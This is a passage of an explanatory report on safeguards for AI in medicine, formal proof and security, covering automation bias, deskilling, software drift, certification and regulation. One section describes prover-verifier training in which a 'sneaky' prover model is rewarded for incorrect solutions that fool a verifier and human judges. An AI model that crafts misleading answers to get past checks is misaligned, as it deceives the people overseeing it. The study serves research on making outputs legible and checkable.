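Training does not reliably prevent this. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong suggestions. No untrained doctors took part, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse. In another experiment, the same wrong advice misled doctors about equally whether it came from an AI system or a human expert, so the problem may lie partly in taking advice from any source.

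Sánchez doubts some developers' hope that explanations will help, for instance by highlighting the part of an image that most affected the result. Such explanations are inexact, as Rudin argued, and can change when the image changes slightly. Two methods may also explain the same result in contradictory ways. A persuasive explanation could lead doctors to trust a wrong answer more, but Sánchez rates this claim as only an early signal, and it rests on a critique of explanation methods, not on a trial.

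A proper test would give doctors wrong AI suggestions with and without explanations. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of explanations in mammography, used a suitable measure, the distance of each radiologist's category from the true one and from the one the AI had suggested. When the AI is wrong, a useful explanation should move readings towards the true category, while a merely persuasive one would move them towards the AI's suggestion. A hospital should not count explanations as a safeguard unless a test like this has shown that they help its doctors catch errors.

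### Endoscopists working without AI

Doctors who rely on AI may also get worse at working without it. During a colonoscopy, AI can mark possible polyps on the live video. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 but continued to do some colonoscopies without it. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises the results. In the three months before the change, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate fell to 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without AI.

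The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but AI may not have caused it. The patients differed between the two periods, and Zhou suspects that the analysis did not adjust for all the differences. The study also did not report how long the doctors spent looking for growths. Venet Osmani points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the endoscopists may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that doctors who averaged more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient, which matters more for preventing cancer, hardly changed.

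A larger study in Norway did not find a loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers counted the patients in whom the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

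| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In the Norwegian study, the experienced endoscopists' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before it, with a 95% interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. In the Polish study, the odds were 31% lower after adjusting for differences between patients. The Norwegian result is therefore hard to reconcile with a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, but it does not rule out a smaller loss.

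Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. Doctors at a hospital whose system fails for one day would be in the same situation as the Polish doctors. The studies also counted different growths, and some of the inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, one of them only 14.

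The Norwegian paper discusses a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline. But doctors tend to improve with practice over that time, which could hide a loss.

If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, trials could overstate its benefit. Suppose endoscopists found adenomas in 28% of patients before AI arrived, and now find them in 30% with AI and 22% without it. A trial comparing the two would report a gain of eight percentage points, although detection has risen by only two points since before AI. Zhou says that Budzyń and colleagues raised this possibility about earlier trials, but thinks it is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had already used AI.

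### How performance evidence expires

By the time a trial reports its results, a newer version of the software may have replaced the one it tested. The Swedish mammography trial used version 1.7 of its software, enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022, and published its main result in January 2026. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7 with version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the highest score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. The two versions barely differed on interval cancers.

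The new version therefore looks better. But in the Swedish trial, the highest score also determined which mammograms a second radiologist read, so a clinic that installs the new version changes which women get a second reader. The trial did not test that change.

Moving a system to another hospital can have a similar effect. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with Epic's second version, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37, although both had adjusted the model to their own patients. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases. A hospital that is slow to run blood counts will also have more patients without a reliable score. None of these studies isolated the effect of new imaging equipment, but the network that relied on the word "portable" on chest X-rays shows how a change of machine could matter.

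Doctors' behavior can also change the evidence. The sepsis study counted patients as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered antibiotics and a test for infection. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have prompted some of these orders, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. Alerts could also make the model look less accurate. If an alert leads to early treatment that prevents organ damage, the patient never meets the definition of sepsis, and the study counts a useful alert as false. The number of sepsis cases did not change noticeably after the new model came into use, so probably neither effect was large in this study.

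Local records may not show a decline in performance for a long time, whatever rules regulators set for monitoring after release. At the rate in the Swedish trial, a programme that screens 10,000 women a year with AI would expect about 16 interval cancers. A 20% increase would add about three, but the yearly number typically varies by about four through chance alone. The programme would need more than six years of results before an increase of that size was likely to stand out, and by then it would probably be using different software.

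## Oversight proposals and the evidence for each

Hospital records may take years to reveal a fault, and a proof checker cannot detect that someone proved the wrong theorem. Experts, conference organisers, certification bodies and regulators have proposed other safeguards. Most of these target one kind of failure, and for several there is no evidence yet that they work.

### Five experts and one proof

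OpenAI sent its proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists to five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross. Lean could determine whether the formal proof was valid. In early November, Douglas and colleagues were checking whether its definitions matched standard usage in physics and mathematics, and whether it agreed with the written proof.

This is how they discovered that the formal theorem was slightly too weak. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind its construction, which no proof checker could have detected.

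The committee withheld the material during its review, and mathematicians objected. On 5 November, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) reported that the committee hoped to release the Lean proof the following week, but that another 1,147 pages would have to wait. *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (Lausson, 2026) reported that the Lean files came out on 10 November. On 25 November Douglas and colleagues released everything else they had, marked it as unassessed and listed the problems they knew of. They still favour a short, fixed delay, so that a proof can be published with an account of what it establishes. But they concluded that the group applying such a policy should not also set it, and they will not impose delays before physicists have discussed the question openly.

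The committee in this case caught a real fault that the kernel could not have caught, but one case can't show how often committees succeed. Their main drawback is the amount of expert time they need. OpenAI sorted its October results into 372 groups. If five experts spent a week on each, the work would take 1,860 expert-weeks, or about 40 working years. Committees are therefore practical only for the most important results. Quick tests of the statements, which Xena recommends for all AI-written Lean code, could help people decide which results need a committee.

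A review can also go out of date. Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, describes connecting two large Lean repositories and warns that a statement's meaning may change when the code it depends on changes. For example, Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem would become the true theorem, with no change to its text, if the library's natural numbers started at 1 instead of 0. If a change made a true theorem false, its proof would stop compiling, but a change that only weakened the theorem might go unnoticed. Reviewers can guard against this by comparing every definition behind a statement with the version they reviewed. Guu calls unreviewed definitions that later work builds on "semantic debt", and sees no substitute for the judgement of maintainers and experts.

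### Authors who have to explain their work

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now asks authors to show that they understand their own papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* explains that AI makes it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them, and that people who do so could probably not answer questions at the conference.

Each STOC 2027 submission needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the result. Under the conference's *Author Video Instructions*, authors may use AI to prepare the slides but must give the talk themselves and appear on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

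The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, and perhaps many more without new rules. STOC lists 1,665, even though each author may submit at most five. At 25 minutes each, the videos would last about 694 hours in total. If three of the 99 programme committee members watched each video, each member would spend an average of about 21 hours watching.

STOC calls its new policies experiments, and no results are available yet. Because nobody can interrupt a video with a question, an author could rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote. A short live interview would be a harder test. The video also tests the author's understanding rather than the theorem, and an author may explain a flawed proof well or a correct one badly. The organisers could measure the rule's value by asking reviewers to record their opinion of a paper before and after watching the video.

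### Making machine proofs shorter or clearer

Some researchers try to make proofs easier to read. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski et al., 2025) trains a model to shorten Lean proofs. The model proposes several shorter versions, then starts again from the shortest one that Lean accepts. Nobody has to trust the model, because Lean checks every version.

Proof length fell by an average of 87% for a set of competition problems, 57% for harder university-level problems and 49% for four proofs of Olympiad problems. These averages count every proof equally. The total length of the university-level proofs fell by only 45%, because long proofs are harder to shorten. Halving the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis would still leave 8.5 million lines. Shorter proofs often take less time to check, but Gu and colleagues did not test whether people understood them better.

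A short proof can also be hard to understand. *Proof-Refactor* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses AI agents to find useful steps inside a proof, turn them into separate lemmas and rewrite the proof to use those lemmas. On 96 problems, the average readability score given by an AI judge rose to 4.18, compared with 3.67 for an existing AI tool. People reviewed 28 of the problems and agreed with the judge about which method did better in 21 of them, compared with about 14 expected by chance.

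*Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) tested readers' understanding directly. Their software produces a Lean version of a written proof and uses it to work through the proof with numbers the reader chooses. One theorem is that x² − 1 is not prime for any whole number x greater than 2. The expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1), so for x = 5 it is 4 × 6 = 24. For x = 2 it is 1 × 3 = 3, which is prime, and the software marks the assertions that fail.

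In a study with 16 participants, those who used this software answered questions about proofs more accurately and in more detail than those who had the written proof and a chatbot. This is encouraging, but the proofs were at introductory university level, and each already had a version written for people. Nobody has shown that such a tool can help a reader understand a proof that exists only as millions of lines of code.

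### Training models to write checkable arguments

A model could instead learn to write clearly from the start. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this with school mathematics problems. Their method repeats three steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A larger model, the prover, learns two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In the sneaky role, it earns them for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.
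3. A new verifier trains on solutions from both roles, and the next round begins.

The researchers also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training a model only to get right answers made its solutions so strange that people judged them less accurately and more slowly. With the new method, people got better at judging the helpful solutions from round to round. By the last round, those solutions were about as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct.

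People also got worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study had design flaws. If the finding is right, the method also produces a model that is good at misleading people, and a developer would have to keep that model under control.

Training for clarity also reduced accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the 2024 model solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only for right answers. They tried to avoid this loss by training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form. With much smaller models, the solver was right on 57.0% of problems, and the rewritten solutions were right on 56.9%. Their version of the original method was right on 22.3%, perhaps partly because it gave the model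 no room to reason before writing. They did not test the rewritten solutions on people.

A kernel already checks the steps of a formal proof far better than a small language model can. Legibility training would be more useful where no kernel can help, such as for explanations of what a specification means or of an AI system's reasons for a diagnosis. But the method needs training problems with known answers, and those answers are much harder to get for these tasks than for school mathematics.

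### What certification accepts as evidence

Certification bodies decide what evidence a developer must supply. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, has seven assurance levels, of which EAL7 is the highest. DO-178C covers aircraft software, and its supplement DO-333 covers formal methods. IEC 62304 covers the development and maintenance of medical device software.

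| Standard | Evidence it accepts | Must someone qualify the proof tool? | What applies after a tool bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria, EAL7 | Formal security policy, specification and high-level design, with proofs connecting them; a mapping from the design to the code; tests and attempted attacks | No general qualification rule; the evaluators judge the evidence | The certificate covers one version, and the developer analyses the effect of any change |
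| DO-178C with DO-333 | Formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests, with some testing on the real computer | Yes, if the tool replaces a required activity and nobody verifies its output | Analysis of how a change to the tool affects its qualification |
| IEC 62304 | Documented reviews and tests, stricter where a failure could kill or seriously injure; proof is optional | No, but developers must control the versions of tools that could affect the software | General rules on problem reports, changes and repeated tests |

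EAL7 requires formal proofs only down to the high-level design. The developer must also show how the design corresponds to the code, but not by formal proof. Brossard therefore overstates the requirement in writing that EAL7 demands a mathematical proof that the implementation matches its specification. The seL4 proofs go further than EAL7 in this respect, and an EAL7 label on a product doesn't mean that anyone has proved its code correct.

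The aviation rule on tools suits AI-written proofs well, because if a separate checker verifies everything an AI system writes, only the checker should need qualification. DO-333 also requires developers to state and justify every assumption in their analysis, which targets gaps in the model of the environment.

None of the three standards has a specific rule for soundness bugs. Brossard advises organisations to recheck existing proofs with the repaired kernel, which takes little time. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in under two minutes, and even the longest calculation in the Kepler proof would take only about two days on 100 processors. People found five faults in Lean's kernel and runtime in July and August 2026, so a full re-evaluation after every repair would be impractical. Certifiers could instead require developers to keep their proofs in a form that other checkers can read, and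 to rerun them within days of a repair.

Certifiers also need to consider who supplies the checker. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* argues that a company that sells both the AI and the verification has a conflict of interest. *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026) quotes de Moura as saying in October that Lean had two verified checkers and that a third was coming soon. But Claude wrote the checker con-leche, so a certifier reviewing a proof by Claude should also run a checker from a different source.

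There is little direct evidence that certification prevents failures. In one case, certification evaluators missed EUCLEAK, a weakness that Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab described in 2024. Attackers with physical access to some Infineon security chips could recover secret keys, because the time taken by one calculation depended on a secret. Evaluators had looked for leaks of this general kind, but by Roche's count the weakness went undetected for 14 years and through about 80 high-level Common Criteria evaluations.

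### Medical regulation

In the United States, medical device manufacturers must validate their devices, including the software. A proof can support verification, but it cannot replace this validation. Since February 2026 the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for device manufacturers. The standard also requires them to validate the software they use in their quality systems, before first use and, where appropriate, after changes. That requirement would probably cover a proof assistant if a manufacturer relied on it to verify a design.

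The law also limits how far a developer can avoid regulation by leaving the decision to a doctor. Since 2016 it has exempted some software that advises doctors, but only if the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations, which is difficult when the system is opaque.

Another rule addresses drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as software, patients or equipment change. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to submit a plan for future changes to the FDA and, once it is approved, make those changes without a new application. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the changes, explain how they will test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks.

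The newer version of the Swedish mammography software gave its highest score to more of the cancers found at screening, so such a plan would accept it if the plan only set a minimum for that share. But if the new version also gave its highest score to more healthy women, radiologists would have more mammograms to read twice, so the plan would need a separate limit on how many healthy women get that score. Nobody appears to have shown yet that devices with such plans fail less often than others.

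After a device is released, its manufacturer generally has 30 days to report deaths and serious injuries the device may have caused, and five working days to report some urgent problems. The FDA can also order studies of certain devices. But someone has to notice an incident before it can be reported, and a doctor who misses a cancer may never learn that the software was partly responsible.

Screening programmes could detect a rise in interval cancers sooner by pooling their results. A single programme may need more than six years. Twelve programmes of the same size would together screen enough women in about six months, although they would then have to wait for the cancers to appear. A regulator could require them to share results and record the software version, and would then have a much better chance of detecting a decline in the software's performance before the next version arrived.

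The European Union already requires manufacturers of medical devices to collect information about their devices in use. Its AI Act adds duties for AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. Manufacturers of these devices must manage risks, control the quality of their training data, keep logs, monitor performance and design the system so that people can oversee it. They can also specify future changes in advance, much as they can under the FDA's plans.

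The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to 2 August 2028, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to that date in May 2026. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed applying the duties mainly through the EU's medical device rules. If lawmakers adopt that proposal, the form of the duties could also change.

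To address overtrust, the Act requires manufacturers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. The chest X-ray experiment with an unreliable system showed that awareness is a weak safeguard. A stronger rule would require manufacturers to show that doctors using the system notice a stated share of its errors.

### An assurance case for an encryption library

Since 2014, the FDA has recommended that infusion pumps have assurance cases like the one for the neutron beam machine. The short case below is for a fictional encryption library that protects scans sent from a hospital's scanner to its archive. The library uses AES-GCM, a standard method that encrypts messages and detects tampering.

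| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions | Withdraw the claim if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine code follows the AES-GCM standard | A formal proof that three different checkers accept; the specification passes the standard's published tests | The specification and the model of the processor are right | A repaired checker rejects the proof, or a published test fails |
| Running time does not reveal the key | A proof about the machine code; measurements on the hospital's hardware | The manufacturer's list of constant-time instructions is right | The hospital changes processors, or the manufacturer changes its list |
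| Nobody without the key can read or alter a scan | A security reduction; years of failed attacks on AES | AES is hard to break, keys are unpredictable and no nonce repeats | A national agency advises against AES-GCM, or logs show a repeated nonce |
| The hospital runs the version that the proofs cover | A digital fingerprint, which the system compares at every start | Nobody has altered the program that makes the comparison | The fingerprints differ |

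The first two claims rest mainly on proof. The third rests partly on the failure of past attacks, and the hospital's scans are safe only if that claim holds. The table shows this, which the label "formally verified" on a product page would hide.

The conditions for withdrawal have to be specific. "Withdraw if someone finds a serious attack on AES" is too vague. If the library had used the elliptic curve P-256 and a similar condition, the hospital's staff could have argued through the first week of December 2026 about whether the NSA's advice met it. A published warning from a named agency is easier to recognise. The hospital must also name the person who decides and have another algorithm ready, or it will be tempted to keep the claim because it has no replacement.

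Leveson criticised safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) because people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. A well-organised argument may make this confirmation bias harder to notice. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case was less than two years old. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the case had missed the danger and had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway".

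One response is to make reviewers argue against the assurance case. For the encryption library, a separate team could earn a bonus for each assumption it proved false. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby recommend recording every such doubt, and the reason for accepting or rejecting it, in a method they call Assurance 2.0. This seems sensible, and determined outsiders in bug hunts do find faults that developers miss. A fair test of assurance cases would give teams systems with known faults and compare how many they found with and without one. Until someone runs such a test on a reasonable scale, an assurance case is best seen as only a way to organise existing evidence.

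### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending formal proof to AI systems that act in the world. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that anyone can check.

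The artificial pancreas is a small example of the same structure. Its world model is the simple model of the patient's body, its specification is the target range for glucose, and a mathematical proof connects the two. The verified neural network for antibiotic doses is another. Nobody has yet produced such a guarantee for a general-purpose AI system.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof about a model gives no strong guarantee about the physical world. He argues that people cannot model the most worrying threats in enough detail or measure the starting conditions accurately enough. No existing model, for example, can predict everything a new molecule will do in a human body. The artificial pancreas supports this objection, because virtual patients' glucose sometimes rose above the theorem's guaranteed range in a more detailed simulator.

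Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this problem and argue that a world model can be incomplete. It can be deliberately cautious, allowing for more behaviour than the real world will produce, and a runtime monitor can switch the system to a safer mode when the model's predictions fail. Nora Ammann, one of their co-authors, added in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the approach aims for high confidence relative to a stated model rather than certainty about the world, and that engineers in other safety-critical fields already work this way.

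Caution has drawbacks, however, as the invented insulin controller illustrates. It allows up to 5 mU/L of extra insulin in the blood when glucose reaches 70, which is safe for patients with up to 1.3 times the average sensitivity. The designer would have to lower the limit to about 2.2 mU/L to give patients with three times the average sensitivity the same margin of safety. The controller would then limit insulin more strictly for everyone, and many patients would spend longer with high glucose. A wider model also helps only with the kinds of variation its designer thought of. If the model leaves out exercise, no range of insulin sensitivities is certain to cover a patient who goes running.

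The reply therefore works for narrow devices with a safe fallback and a reasonably good model, such as a radiotherapy machine that can switch off its beam. For an AI system that designs drugs or gives medical advice to millions of people, the objection is still stronger than the reply.

### Which practices catch which failures

In the table, a practice counts as tested if someone has shown that it catches real examples of the failure.

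| Failure | Practices that catch it or limit the harm | Best evidence so far | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong statement | Independent review of definitions; tests on known cases; expert committees for major results | The Yang–Mills committee found a theorem that was too weak, and an audit found mistakes in 11 of 50 reviewed statements | Tested, but misses some errors |
| Faulty checker | Several different checkers; rechecking after each repair | Nanoda rejected most of the false proofs from summer 2026 | Tested on known faults only |
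| Unmodelled environment | Tests where proved code meets other software; runtime monitors; listed assumptions | A testing toolkit detected 13 of the 16 faults that had inspired it | Partly tested |
| False assumption, such as a "hard" problem that is easy | Continued attempts to break it; hybrids and agility to limit the damage | Researchers studied the problem behind SIKE for 11 years before two of them broke it | **No tested remedy** that works in time |
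| Drift in proved software | Rerunning the proofs and comparing the definitions after every change | A checker rejects any proof that a change has broken | Tested, except for changes in meaning |
| Drift in clinical systems | New local tests; approved change plans; pooled monitoring | Tests at new hospitals exposed the weak sepsis model, but only after hundreds had adopted it | **No tested remedy** for slow decline |
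| Overtrust | Training, warnings and explanations; author videos; assurance cases that include the opposing argument | Doctors with 20 hours of training still reasoned less accurately when they received wrong advice | **No tested remedy** |
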